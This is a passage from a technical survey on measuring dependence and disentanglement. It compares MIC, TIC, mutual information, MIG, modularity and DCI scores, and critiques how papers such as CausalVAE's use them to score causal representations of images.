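Reshef and colleagues replied with a much larger simulation study that combined three sample sizes, four ways of spacing the points and three ways of adding noise. MICe was the most equitable measure in 32 of the 36 settings. The table gives the widest interpretable interval for each kind of setting, as a range over the ways of spacing the points, and smaller numbers are better. For mutual information, it uses the better of two values of k in each setting.

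| Points | Noise in y only: MICe | Noise in y only: mutual information | Noise in x or both: MICe | Noise in x or both: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.35–0.43 | 0.59–1.00 | 0.50–0.65 | 0.69–1.00 |
| 500 | 0.21–0.25 | 0.43–0.45 | 0.34–0.51 | 0.57–0.96 |
| 5,000 | 0.12–0.16 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.23–0.39 | 0.30–0.58 |

Mutual information did best in the remaining four settings, all with 5,000 points and noise in y only. Kinney and Atwal had tested one of these four. Reshef and colleagues call the margin small, but the intervals for mutual information were little more than half as wide as those for MICe. With k = 1, the value Kinney and Atwal used, the intervals for mutual information were 0.17 to 0.18 wide, and MICe did slightly better.

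The study is thorough, but its results for MICe are slightly better than an ordinary user should expect. For each sample size, Reshef and colleagues chose the MICe parameters that gave the best equitability. They tuned the Kraskov method in the same way, but a user who accepts a library's defaults doesn't get this advantage with either method. They also dropped five of their 21 curves from most of the settings, because every measure did badly on them. Several of the five have very steep sections.

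Testing an encoder on the Pendulum images most resembles the four settings in which MICe performed worse. The labels give each factor exactly, so all the error is in the code, and there are thousands of images. The match is imperfect because an encoder's errors need not be Gaussian. Still, the simulations give no reason to prefer MIC to mutual information for data of this kind.

Mutual information is infinite for any noiseless relationship between continuous variables, so an estimate for a perfect code depends on the estimator and the sample size rather than the code. Kinney and Atwal made this point in response to the 2011 paper, which treated differences between such estimates as a defect of mutual information itself. The same objection applies to using the estimates to rank two nearly perfect codes.

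Speed is no longer a deciding factor in choosing between MIC and the Kraskov method. Kinney and Atwal found the original MIC program about 600 times slower than the Kraskov method. In later timings by Reshef and colleagues, analyzing a pair of variables with 5,000 points took 0.04 seconds with the Kraskov method and between 0.02 and 0.34 seconds with MICe, depending on its settings.

### Detecting weak dependence

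Simon and Tibshirani, and separately Gorfine, Heller and Heller, raised a different objection to MIC, about its power, which is the probability that a test detects a dependence that exists. Kinney and Atwal report that both groups found in simulations that MIC had less power than distance correlation, an existing measure. A researcher who used MIC to test for dependence would therefore miss some relationships that distance correlation could detect.

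Reshef and colleagues reran the test on Simon and Tibshirani's eight relationships, which include a line, a circle and two sine waves, with 500 points per sample. Their results support the objection to MIC as people had been using it. The original MIC, with its default α of 0.6, ranked last of twelve entries in average power over a range of noise levels, behind even Pearson's coefficient. TICe ranked second, after S^DDP, which also sums scores over many grids, and MICe with a retuned α ranked seventh.

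The order depends on how one measures power. When Reshef and colleagues instead ranked the entries by the weakest relationship each could detect half the time, TICe came first, MICe second and the default MIC eighth. Much of that improvement came from a single high-frequency sine wave. Without it, MICe dropped to fifth and the default MIC to eleventh.

They attribute the poor result to the default α, which was chosen in the 2011 paper for equitability. This default allows 41 cells for 500 points, far more than the 4 to 12 that suit a test of independence, so no single α is best for both purposes.

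Power probably matters less for scoring representations than for exploring data. With thousands of images, almost any measure will detect that a code follows a factor. Reshef and colleagues themselves doubt that small differences in power are worth pursuing for pairs of variables. They cite an analysis of real gene-expression data in which a statistic related to S^DDP found 3,312 relationships, and Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks found 74 percent of them.

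### The score of unrelated variables

The low end of the scale needs care as well, because chance alone lifts MIC above zero for independent variables. If the grid is fixed in advance, the average excess in mutual information for n points is about

(k − 1)(l − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits.

With 1,000 points and the default cap (α = 0.6), the largest two-row grid is 2-by-31 and has an excess of 0.02 bits. Raising α to 0.8 allows a 2-by-125 grid, which has an excess of 0.09 bits. With 6,000 points and α at 0.6, the largest two-row grid has an excess of only 0.01 bits.

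These figures are too low for MIC itself, because MIC places the grid lines where the chance pattern is strongest and keeps the best result. According to Kinney and Atwal, the noiseless curves in the 2011 paper's comparison had 320 points each. If the random scatter that scored 0.18 there also had 320 points, the cap was 31 cells, and a fixed two-row grid would have had an excess of only about 0.03. The MICe scores of minepy's 320 unrelated draws were much lower, probably mostly because the cap was nine cells, although the estimator also differed.

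A MIC of 0.2 may therefore be no higher than chance in a test on 300 images but above chance in a test on 6,000. Shuffling the factor labels and computing MIC again with the same n and α gives the chance baseline, much as MICtools shuffles values for TICe. A paper could report this baseline next to its scores.

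## How are MIC and TIC used to score causal representations?

Most papers that score causal representations with MIC and TIC follow CausalVAE, Yang and colleagues' variational autoencoder with a causal graph. They compute both measures between each code and the label of the factor it should represent, then average over the factors. A high average mainly indicates that the model had labels to learn from, and is weak evidence that it has learned which factor causes which.

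### How CausalVAE uses labels

CausalVAE has two extra layers between its encoder and its decoder. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers ε, one for each factor, which should be independent of each other. The causal layer then combines them into the codes z:

z = Aᵀz + ε, and therefore z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε.

Here, I is the identity matrix and A is a table of weights that the model learns. The entry in row j and column i is the strength of the arrow from code j to code i. With the correct graph for Pendulum, the code for shadow length is a weighted sum of the codes for the two angles, plus its own ε. A mask layer then recomputes each code from its parents with a mildly non-linear function, and the decoder generates the image from the recomputed codes. Interventions happen in the mask layer, where a change to one code reaches its children but not its parents.

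The labels, which Yang and colleagues write as u, come in at nearly every stage. They write the encoder as h(x, u), a function of both the image and its labels. The labels also shape the prior. An ordinary VAE pulls every code towards the same fixed distribution, but CausalVAE pulls code i towards a normal distribution centred on label i. If the encoder returns a mean m and variance s² for a code, and the prior has mean u and variance 1, the penalty is

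½ [(m − u)² + s² − 1 − ln s²].

The first term is the squared error of an ordinary regression, so part of the training consists of making each code predict its label. (For the synthetic images, the appendix sets the prior's variance to the size of the label instead of 1. This changes the weight of the squared error but not its aim.)

CausalVAE also learns the graph from the labels. Before the main training, it spends 10 epochs (passes through the data) learning only A, by predicting each label from the others under the constraint that the graph has no cycles. This step doesn't use the images. In *Do-Operation Guided Causal Representation Learning with Reduced Supervision Strength*, which predates *Shadow Datasets*, Zhu, Xie and AbdAlmageed (2022) object that CausalVAE therefore gets its causal relations from the labels rather than the images.

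### The published scores

Yang and colleagues describe their scores only as MIC and TIC between the representation and the labels. Zhu and colleagues specify that they compute the measure between each label and its corresponding code and take the mean over all factors, so a Pendulum score is the average of four numbers.

The comparison includes one other model trained with labels, ConditionVAE, which has no causal layer. The remaining three were trained without labels: β-VAE, LadderVAE (which arranges its codes in a hierarchy), and a version of CausalVAE without the mask layer or the label-centred prior.

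Besides Pendulum, the sets of factors are Flow, CelebA(SMILE) and CelebA(BEARD). Flow consists of synthetic images of a ball in a cup that is filled with water and has a hole in its side. The ball's size affects the water height, and the water height and the hole's position affect the stream that runs out. The other two sets use CelebA's face photographs. CelebA(SMILE) covers gender, smiling, open eyes and open mouth, and CelebA(BEARD) covers age, gender, baldness and beard. Each cell below gives MIC and then TIC, in percent.

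| Data | CausalVAE | ConditionVAE | β-VAE | CausalVAE without labels | LadderVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 / 81.6 | 93.8 / 80.5 | 22.6 / 12.5 | 21.2 / 12.0 | 22.4 / 12.8 |
| Flow | 72.1 / 56.4 | 75.5 / 56.5 | 23.6 / 12.5 | 22.8 / 12.4 | 34.3 / 24.4 |
| CelebA(SMILE) | 83.7 / 71.6 | 78.8 / 66.1 | 22.5 / 9.9 | 27.2 / 14.6 | 23.5 / 10.3 |
| CelebA(BEARD) | 92.3 / 83.3 | 89.8 / 78.7 | 22.4 / 9.8 | 11.4 / 20.0 | 23.5 / 8.1 |

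In every row, the models trained with labels score at least 37 points higher on MIC than the models trained without them. The two labelled models, CausalVAE and ConditionVAE, differ by at most 5 points, and ConditionVAE, which has no causal layer, scores higher on Flow. The standard errors reported by Yang and colleagues are large relative to these differences. On Pendulum, the scores differ by 1.3 points, with standard errors of 2.4 for CausalVAE and 3.3 for ConditionVAE. None of the four MIC differences between the two models reaches twice its standard error. In the caption of the original table, Yang and colleagues write that CausalVAE has the best alignment among all methods, which the Flow row contradicts.

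The cut-down CausalVAE has a TIC of 20.0 and a MIC of 11.4 on CelebA(BEARD). If normalised TIC is the average entry of the characteristic matrix, it cannot exceed the largest entry, which is MIC, so at least one of these scores must be wrong. The two may have been swapped.

Yang and colleagues' images from Flow show how little one can learn about causes from the scores. ConditionVAE has a higher MIC than CausalVAE on these images, but when they changed its code for water height or water flow, the ball changed size too. The ball is a cause, so it should have stayed the same, as it did in CausalVAE when they changed the water height. They conclude that supervision alone does not guarantee a causal representation.

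This follows from the equations. Let z* be the list of codes that best matches the labels. For any graph without cycles, right or wrong, the causal layer returns z* if the encoder returns ε = (I − Aᵀ)z*. A wrong graph may leave the numbers in ε dependent on each other, and one term of the training loss penalises that, but MIC and TIC are not calculated from ε.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on Pendulum. They started copies of CausalVAE with different graphs, some correct and some wrong, and prevented training from adding any arrow that was missing at the start. MIC and TIC correlated only weakly with the standard measures of how many arrows a graph has right. (This is why they proposed PosMIC and NegMIC, which involve interventions.)

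The number of labels, by contrast, makes a large difference. With labels for only 10 percent of the Pendulum images, CausalVAE's MIC fell from 95.1 to 64.7 and ConditionVAE's from 93.8 to 63.2. On Flow, their MIC scores fell to 53.2 and 55.7, respectively, with ConditionVAE still slightly ahead.

But labels are not the only kind of supervision that can produce a high score. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on pairs of images without any labels, and it scored 86.6 on Pendulum and 65.5 on Flow. During training, the program swaps the codes for the causes between two images, lets the causal layer update the effects, and requires each decoded picture to match the other original. It is unclear why this would give each angle its own code, because the swap exchanges both angles at once, and a pair of codes that mixed them would also meet this requirement.

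### Could the encoder copy the labels?

The score is still informative when a code has been trained to predict its label. If the encoder receives only new images at test time, a high MIC shows that it has learned to predict the factors from pixels, just as high test accuracy does for any other predictor. The score then measures how well a supervised network performs the task it was trained on. A plain regression network trained on the same labels would be the natural baseline, since its outputs can be scored with the same protocol.

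An encoder that receives the labels at test time could ignore the image, return the labels as codes and get a perfect score. The rest of the training might not discourage this, because the four Pendulum labels determine nearly everything in the picture, so a decoder could still draw it correctly from copied labels.

Yang and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about whether this can happen. The equations and figure captions describe codes computed from both the image and the labels, and Zhu and colleagues also say the labels are part of CausalVAE's input during training. But in the appendix's list of network layers, the Pendulum encoder begins with 4 × 96 × 96 inputs, which is exactly the number of values in one image and leaves no room for labels. If the list is accurate, the encoder saw only images and could not have copied the labels.

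According to another sentence in the appendix, the codes in all the VAE-based methods "are sampled from" the label-centred prior, and their variance is then multiplied by 0.1. If this were literally true, the problem would be worse, because a code could score a high MIC without using the image. For example, if a label is +1 for half the faces and −1 for the other half, a random draw centred on the label with a variance of 0.1 has an MIC of 0.99 with that label. The sentence is probably just loosely worded, because it also covers the unsupervised methods, which have no such prior.

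It is also unclear whether MIC and TIC were computed on images the models had not seen in training. In the appendix, Yang and colleagues report setting aside about 1,000 Pendulum images and 15 percent of CelebA for testing, but in the main text they write that they trained every model on all images in the dataset. They do not specify which images they used for MIC and TIC.

Fan and colleagues ruled out copying in their own model. According to *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning*, its encoder takes only the image as input, to avoid leaking information from the labels. A model that does take labels as input can be tested by pairing each image with another image's labels and computing the scores again. If the codes follow the wrong labels instead of the factors in the image, the encoder is copying the labels.

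### Missing settings

Yang and colleagues do not report the value of α, the number of images scored or whether they normalised TIC, all of which a reader would also need to reproduce the table. They give TIC as a percentage, so it is presumably normalised.

A more serious gap is that the paper does not explain how it gets a single score for each factor. MIC and TIC take one number from each variable, but CausalVAE represents each factor by several numbers, four for the synthetic images and 32 for the faces. The paper could have averaged each factor's numbers before scoring, scored each number separately and averaged the scores, or kept only the best score.

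The choice can change the score substantially. Suppose a label is +1 for half the faces and −1 for the rest, and each of the 32 numbers in a block equals the label plus independent standard normal noise. With unlimited data, any one of the numbers has a MIC of 0.49 with the label. Averaging all 32 cancels most of the noise, and the average has a MIC of 1.00, so the same representation could be reported as mediocre or perfect. The difference would be negligible if the noise had a variance of 0.1, so the problem may be smaller in practice, but the published table doesn't show whether it is.

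### Matching codes to factors

Supervised training ties each code to the label in the same position. Without labels, the codes can come out in any order. A β-VAE could capture the pendulum's angle perfectly in its third code, and a protocol that compared only the first code with the angle would miss it.

Pairing codes with labels by position can therefore be very unfair to an unsupervised model. Suppose that four factors are independent and that a network captures each of them perfectly, but in a random order. On average, one of the four codes lands in the right place, so the expected score is about 25 percent. The unlabelled models in the table score 21 to 27 percent in most cases, but probably because their codes mix the factors or miss some of them. If the codes were perfect but randomly ordered, the score would vary between 0, 25, 50 and 100 percent from one training run to the next,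 with a standard deviation of about 25 points. The standard errors for these models are mostly between 1 and 5 points, which would then require a great many runs. Yang and colleagues do not describe their matching rule, however, so the low scores could be partly due to it.

The usual alternative is to compare every code with every factor and give each factor its best match. Zhu and colleagues do this with MIC for models trained without labels. However, their MIC and TIC figures for the older models are almost identical to those of Yang and colleagues and appear to have been copied from them. The scores they compare, 86.6 for their own model trained without labels and 22.6 for β-VAE, may therefore come from different matching rules.

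Picking the best match inflates the score in two ways. The smaller effect is due to chance. In minepy's example, which compares eight variables with four others, all unrelated random numbers, the average MICe over the 32 pairs is 0.019. Treating the eight as factors and the four as codes, and keeping only the best code for each factor, raises the average to 0.028. The increase would be larger with more codes. Choosing the matches on one half of the images and scoring them on the other half removes this effect.

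The larger effect comes from codes that serve several factors. In this made-up table of MIC values, the second code depends strongly on both angles and the first code on neither:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum angle | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Light angle | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Pairing codes with factors by position gives (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.50. Matching each factor to its best code uses code 2 twice and gives 0.85, even though this representation mixes up the two angles. If each code can be matched to only one factor, the best assignment is code 2 for the pendulum and code 1 for the light, which gives 0.60.

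Papers that report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a common score in causal representation learning, differ on whether two factors can be matched to the same code. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) uses the one-to-one assignment of codes to factors with the highest total correlation. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a small network to predict each factor from each code, then averages the best R² for each factor, and the same code can be the best for several factors. Under this second definition, an MCC near 1 means that each factor can be computed from a single code, but different factors may share a code.

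### A ceiling for yes-or-no labels

CelebA's labels take only two values, and this limits MIC in a way that has nothing to do with the representation. Suppose a share q of the faces has the label "bald". No code can provide more information about baldness than there is uncertainty about it, so the mutual information in any grid is at most the label's entropy,

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

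MIC never exceeds the mutual information in its best grid, so H is also an upper bound on MIC. A code that separates the two groups perfectly reaches this bound with a 2-by-2 grid. The same bound applies to the two unequal squares in Reshef and colleagues' footnote.

| Share of faces in the smaller group | Highest possible MIC |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
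| 10% | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 |

A score averaged over several labels cannot exceed their average entropy. CausalVAE's 92.3 on CelebA(BEARD) is therefore possible only if age, gender, baldness and beard have an average entropy of at least 0.923 bits in the images scored. Even if three of these labels each split the images exactly in half, the smaller group for the fourth would have to contain at least about 19 percent of the images. If only 5 percent of the images showed bald people, the average entropy could not exceed 0.82 bits.

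It is unclear whether the published score breaks the limit, because Yang and colleagues do not report how common each label was in the images they scored. They may have scored a balanced selection. Anyone with the list of images could settle the question by counting the labels.

The ceiling also makes scores from different sets of labels hard to compare. CausalVAE's higher MIC on CelebA(BEARD) than on CelebA(SMILE) could reflect better codes or more evenly split labels. Dividing each label's MIC by that label's entropy before averaging would give a perfect code a score of 1 for every label.

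### How later papers have used the scores

Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) use MIC on a different problem in *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models*. Their model learns codes for the factors in an image, then combines them into concepts that suit a particular task. A useful concept for finding hearts on the left side of a picture, for example, combines shape and horizontal position. They tested the model on D-Sprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, and Shapes3D, a set of room scenes.

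| Model | D-Sprites | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| β-VAE with noise | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Concept-discovery model | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| β-VAE trained with labels | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| β-VAE with noise, trained with labels | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Labels again account for the largest differences. Adding them to an ordinary β-VAE raises MIC by about 0.4 on both datasets, and neither version has a causal layer. The concept-discovery model also trains with labels but scores lower than the supervised β-VAEs, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the model having to learn concepts at the same time. When they gave the task more weight in training, task accuracy rose and MIC fell. Here MIC measures what the model gives up to do well at its task, a more modest use than ranking causal models.

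They claim in their appendix that full supervision would mean a MIC of 1. That would be true of a noiseless copy of the labels, but their supervised models reach only 0.80 to 0.93. They also do not explain how they pair six factors with the 16 codes in their networks, so it is unclear how the unsupervised scores of 0.41 to 0.52 compare with the 0.23 that Yang and colleagues reported for β-VAE.

Fan and colleagues' model represents each face with 100 codes. Training ties the first six to six labels, such as gender and smiling, and leaves the other 94 for everything else in the photograph. Fan and colleagues computed MIC and TIC between the codes and the labels and found almost no information about the six factors in those 94 codes. These low scores matter because if some of the 94 also carried information about smiling, changing the smile code would not be enough to change the smile cleanly.

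This use suits the measures better, since TIC was designed to detect dependence of any shape. But the maximum MIC for a rare label is low, so its MIC would be small even for a code that captured it completely. The test also scores each code separately, so it can miss information that codes carry only in combination. Suppose a person smiles exactly when two leftover codes have the same sign. If each code is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other, then neither code alone carries any information about the smile. Both get a score near zero, even though together they determine it. A decoder can combine codes in this way, so training a classifier to predict each label from all 94 codes at once would be a stricter test. Fan and colleagues conclude that the leftover codes "guarantee" a causally disentangled representation, which is more than their result shows.

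Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the abbreviations, though not always for the same thing. *FlexCausal* (2026) uses MIC and TIC to assess whether a model has recovered the true factors, but expands MIC as "Mean Correlation Coefficient", which is the name of MCC. In *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025), MIC stands for mutual information completeness, a score for models that split their representation into two parts, w and z:

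I(y;w) / [I(y;w) + I(y;z)],

where y is the label. If w carries 3 bits about the label and z carries 1, the score is 0.75. It involves no search over grids, and it measures where the information is located rather than how much of it there is.

The citations are also confused. Yang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and *FlexCausal* cite Kinney and Atwal for both MIC and TIC, while Sinha and colleagues cite them only for MIC. Kinney and Atwal proposed neither measure and argued against using MIC. Their paper does not define TIC, which was introduced later.

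## What do scores based on the whole table of codes and factors add?

Scores based on the whole table can detect codes that mix several factors, which an average over matched pairs can miss completely. But each score also misses some problems, and different scores often rank different models highest.

Two coin tosses are enough to show what the average misses. Let u1 and u2 be independent fair bits, and let an encoder return

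z1 = 2·u1 + u2,

z2 = 2·u2 + u1.

The code z1 takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. It is at least 2 exactly when u1 is 1, so a 2-by-2 grid captures u1. It is odd exactly when u2 is 1, so a grid with four columns and two rows captures u2. Both grids give a MIC of 1. The same holds for z2 with the bits exchanged, so all four pairs of code and factor have a MIC of 1.

Each code depends on both bits, but if we match z1 with u1 and z2 with u2, the average MIC is 1, the same as for an encoder that returns the two bits separately. TIC doesn't distinguish the two encoders either, because z1 gives the full bit about u1 at every grid size, as an exact copy would. Only the scores for the two unmatched pairs show this dependence, and the published averages for CausalVAE leave such pairs out.

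### The mutual information gap

The mutual information gap, or MIG, compares each factor's best code with the runner-up. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, define it as

MIG = average over factors of [I(best code; factor) − I(runner-up; factor)] / H(factor),

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. For the mixed bits, both codes carry 1 bit about u1, so the gap is (1 − 1) / 1 = 0, and likewise for u2. For the clean encoder each gap is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. MIG is therefore 0 for the first encoder and 1 for the second.

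Chen and colleagues considered averaging the best code's information without subtracting anything. They chose the gap because, unlike the simpler average, it lowers the score when a rotation has spread the factors over several codes or when a second code repeats what the first contains.

MIG does not measure whether a code carries information about more than one factor. Suppose z1 is still 2·u1 + u2 but z2 is always 0. For each factor, z1 is fully informative and z2 carries no information, so MIG is 1 even though z1 holds both bits. In terms of the three properties, MIG measures compactness but not modularity.

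The original MIG estimator uses the whole probability distribution that the encoder returns for each image and makes a full pass through the data. Many later papers use a simpler method. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, take the mean of the encoder's distribution for 10,000 images, sort each code into 20 bins and compute the mutual information from the counts. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* defines MIG differently, as the information about a label in one part of the representation minus the information about it in another part, divided by the label's entropy. This score is negative when the wrong part contains more information about the label.

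### Modularity and the DCI scores

The modularity score, which Ridgeway and Mozer proposed in 2018, starts from the codes. For each code, it finds the factor with the highest mutual information, I_max, and compares the other factors with it:

modularity of a code = 1 − (sum of I² over the other factors) / [(N − 1) · I_max²],

where N is the number of factors. The result is 1 if the code is informative about only one factor and 0 if it is equally informative about all of them. The score for the representation is the average over codes. Like MIG, it has spread beyond images: *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025), a survey of autoencoders for text, lists both.

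DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Eastwood and Williams proposed together in 2018. They don't use mutual information. Instead, one trains a predictor for each factor that takes all the codes as input, and records how important each code was to each prediction. The calculation then has three parts:

1. For each code, divide its importances by their sum to get shares p over the M factors. The code's disentanglement is 1 + Σ p log_M p, which is 1 if all the importance belongs to one factor and 0 if it is spread evenly. The average gives more weight to codes with more total importance, so a code that contributes nothing doesn't count.
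2. For each factor, do the same with its shares over the codes, using the number of codes as the base of the logarithm. This gives completeness.
3. Measure how accurately the predictors recover the factors. This gives informativeness.

Disentanglement in this narrow sense is modularity, completeness is compactness, and informativeness is explicitness.

The table shows several of these scores for four encoders of the two bits. In every row, each factor has a MIC of 1 with its best code. JEMMIG, one of the newer scores that Carbonneau and colleagues review, is the joint entropy of a factor and its best code minus the gap used in MIG, averaged over factors. Lower values are better. The DCI column assumes decision trees in which every code is a candidate at each split.

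| Codes | MIG | Modularity score | DCI disentanglement | JEMMIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 and u2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2·u1 + u2 and 2·u2 + u1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2·u1 + u2 and a constant | 1 | 0 (first code) | 0 | 1 |
| u1, u1, u2 and u2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The DCI score in the second row is perfect because the predictor is a tree. To predict u1, a tree only needs to test whether z1 is at least 2, so z2 gets no importance, although it contains the same bit. A linear regression would use both codes, because u1 = (2·z1 − z2) / 3. It would give z1 two thirds of the importance and z2 one third, and the disentanglement score would drop to 0.08. Random forests that consider only some of the codes at each split would also give z2 some importance. A DCI score therefore describes how one kind of predictor used the codes, and it can't be interpreted unless the paper names that predictor.

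The last two rows have opposite faults, one code for two factors and two codes for one factor, but the same JEMMIG. For this reason, Carbonneau and colleagues recommend measuring the three properties separately. They also recommend reporting each factor separately, since a model that fails on one factor can have the same average as a model that is mediocre on all.

Two other scores they review also compare factors for each code. MIG-sup, meant to accompany MIG, is the gap between a code's best and second-best factors, averaged over codes. DCIMIG uses the same gaps but counts only the largest gap among each factor's codes. In the table, both would be 1 in the first and last rows and 0 in the middle two. A more recent score, I_m, appears in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026). For independent factors, it reduces to the highest total mutual information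 that a one-to-one assignment of codes to factors can give. It would then share the weakness of matched-pair MIC, since the mixed bits and the clean bits both total 2 bits.

### Weak codes and unused codes

The modularity score ignores how much information a code carries. A code with 0.01 bits of information about one factor and none about the others gets a perfect 1, because the formula divides by the code's largest value. Carbonneau and colleagues found the score too high for codes made of pure noise. DCI also scored noise too high when it used the lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero. It gave noise more than 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness, because some weights were larger than others by chance.

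MIG, by contrast, falls as the codes lose information, even if they remain perfectly separate, because it divides by the factor's entropy. According to *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, MIG, I_m and SAP (a similar gap based on how well a single code predicts a factor) all break down once the codes carry almost no information. A MIG near zero could therefore mean that the codes mix the factors, duplicate them or have lost information about them.

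Codes for unlabelled factors can also lower some scores. Carbonneau and colleagues scored a perfect representation of eight factors while treating only some of the factors as known. The modularity score and MIG-sup fell as the number of known factors fell, although the representation hadn't changed, while MIG and DCI stayed high. This matters for models like the one by Fan and colleagues, which has 94 unlabelled codes.

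### How bins and sample size change the scores

Suppose a factor is evenly distributed around a circle, as hue is, and a code copies it with a uniform error of up to 5 percent of the circle in either direction. No other code contains any information about the factor. With unlimited data, the factor's MIG depends on the number of bins as follows.

| Bins for factor and code | Mutual information (bits) | Entropy of the factor (bits) | MIG |
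|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.32 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 2.82 | 4.32 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 6.64 | 0.48 |

With finer bins, the mutual information approaches its true value of 3.32 bits, but the entropy of the binned factor keeps growing. The MIG of any code with some noise of this kind therefore tends to zero. (Carbonneau and colleagues write that a single bin would make the mutual information as large as possible, but it would make it zero, because everything would fall in the same bin.)

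The placement of the bins can matter even more than their number. Suppose the pendulum's angle p, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, is uniform, and a code equals p³. The code determines the angle exactly, but with 20 bins of equal width, nearly half of the images fall in the code's two middle bins. The mutual information is then 2.96 bits out of a possible 4.32, and the MIG for that factor is 0.68. MIC would still be 1, since its grid lines can move. Bins that each hold the same number of images restore the MIG to 1. *GDLAM* (2026), which presents a model that learns codes for actions in systems such as robots, uses 20 such bins for its modularity score.

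*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) checked whether each of five scores is high for every representation with the property it measures and low for every representation without it. Only MIG passed. One of the paper's counterexamples to SAP is a pair of codes equal to the fifteenth powers of two factors, for which SAP is 0.32. The paper's argument for MIG assumes exact mutual information. If mutual information were estimated with 20 equal-width bins, MIG would be about 0.37 for the same codes, hardly better than SAP.

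Small samples add to the problem because an unrelated code can appear informative by chance. Twenty bins on each axis make 400 cells. With 10,000 images, an unrelated code appears to carry only about 0.03 bits about a factor, which is negligible. With 100 images, most cells are empty and the same code appears to carry about 2 bits, nearly half of the factor's entropy. If that code has the second-highest mutual information with the factor, even a perfect encoder would have a MIG of only about 0.5.

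Published tests are consistent with this. Locatello and colleagues computed each score twice on fresh samples and compared how the two runs ranked the models. The rankings were fairly stable with 10,000 images and much less so with 100. Carbonneau and colleagues compared scores from smaller samples with scores from 100,000 points. With 1,000 points, all the scores they tested were close to their 100,000-point values except two that don't use mutual information.

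Changing the estimator doesn't always change the conclusion. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* reports its scores using two estimators of mutual information, a neural-network estimator called MINE and one based on nearest neighbours. The values differed, but the rankings of the methods were consistent. A ranking within one paper can therefore be sound even if its scores can't be compared with another paper's.

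### Do the scores agree?

Locatello and colleagues made the largest comparison. They trained more than 14,000 models, covering six kinds of VAE, six strengths of the term meant to encourage disentanglement, 50 random starting points and eight image data sets. Each model had ten codes and was trained without labels. Nearly all the scores, with modularity the main exception, correlated with each other across models. The correlations were strong on the simple shapes of dSprites and two of its variants, but only mild on the other data sets. MIG and DCI disentanglement were among the most strongly correlated pairs.

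Even MIG and DCI disentanglement can rank individual models differently. In the same study, one model has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while another has 0.33 and 0.94. The first model's MIG is twice the second's, but its DCI disentanglement is lower, and the factors look about equally well separated in the images that the two models generate.

Another of their experiments shows how the disagreement affects model selection. They used one score to choose a model's settings, trained the model from a new random start and compared it with a randomly chosen model. When judged on the same data by the score used to choose its settings, the model did at least as well 81.9 percent of the time. When judged by a different score, it did so only 62.1 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for choosing at random. Tuning a model on MIG should therefore improve the other scores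 only modestly.

Scores can disagree because they use different tables or because they use different rules for turning a table into a single number. Locatello and colleagues separated these two causes by applying every rule to every kind of table. On the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness correlated strongly with one another, as expected since all three measure compactness, and less strongly with DCI disentanglement. Changing the table while keeping the rule often changed the ranking of models. MIG and DCI disentanglement are therefore less alike than they had seemed. They recommend applying the DCI rule both to importances from boosted trees and to mutual information. In the two-bit example, using mutual information would correct the score from boosted trees, because the DCI rule then gives the mixed codes 0.

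Carbonneau and colleagues trained a β-VAE with 36 combinations of settings on each of two data sets, Cars3D and SmallNORB, and ranked the models by each score. Many pairs of scores agreed weakly, and some gave nearly opposite rankings. Even scores meant to measure the same property could rank different models highest.

The same paper then tested the scores on codes built by formula, with known right answers. When each of four angles was recorded as a sine and a cosine, MIG was 0 and the modularity score was 1. Both are correct by their own definitions, but only the modularity score is much use to someone who considers sine and cosine a sensible way to store an angle. MIG also stays at 0 whether a factor has two identical codes or four, because it compares only the two codes that share the most information with the factor. DCI completeness with random forests fell from 0.7 with two identical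 codes to 0.4 with four.

They judge DCI with random forests the best score overall, but note that it is slow and needs careful tuning. Sepliarskaia and colleagues object to DCI's use of entropy. In their example with 11 factors, each code has 80 percent of its importance for one factor and 2 percent for each of the other ten. DCI disentanglement is only 0.60, although each code clearly belongs to one factor. The score also depends on the number of factors, since the same 80 percent share with two factors would give 0.28.

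The other counterexample is less worrying. It has two codes, and although the second barely reflects its factor, DCI disentanglement is still 0.957 because the first code has almost all the weight. This can happen only if the importances for one factor add up to much less than those for the other. The usual tree importances in scikit-learn, the library that Locatello and colleagues used, add up to 1 for every factor, so the example cannot occur with them.

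### Other dependence measures

The table can also use a measure other than mutual information, and the choice determines which changes to a code affect the score. A measure that is sensitive to most changes gives a lower score to a code that is merely curved, such as p³, while a less sensitive one also gives high scores to codes that are harder to read.

Pearson's coefficient, the usual basis of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), does not change when values are shifted or rescaled. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks, so it also stays the same when values are stretched unevenly, as long as their order is kept.

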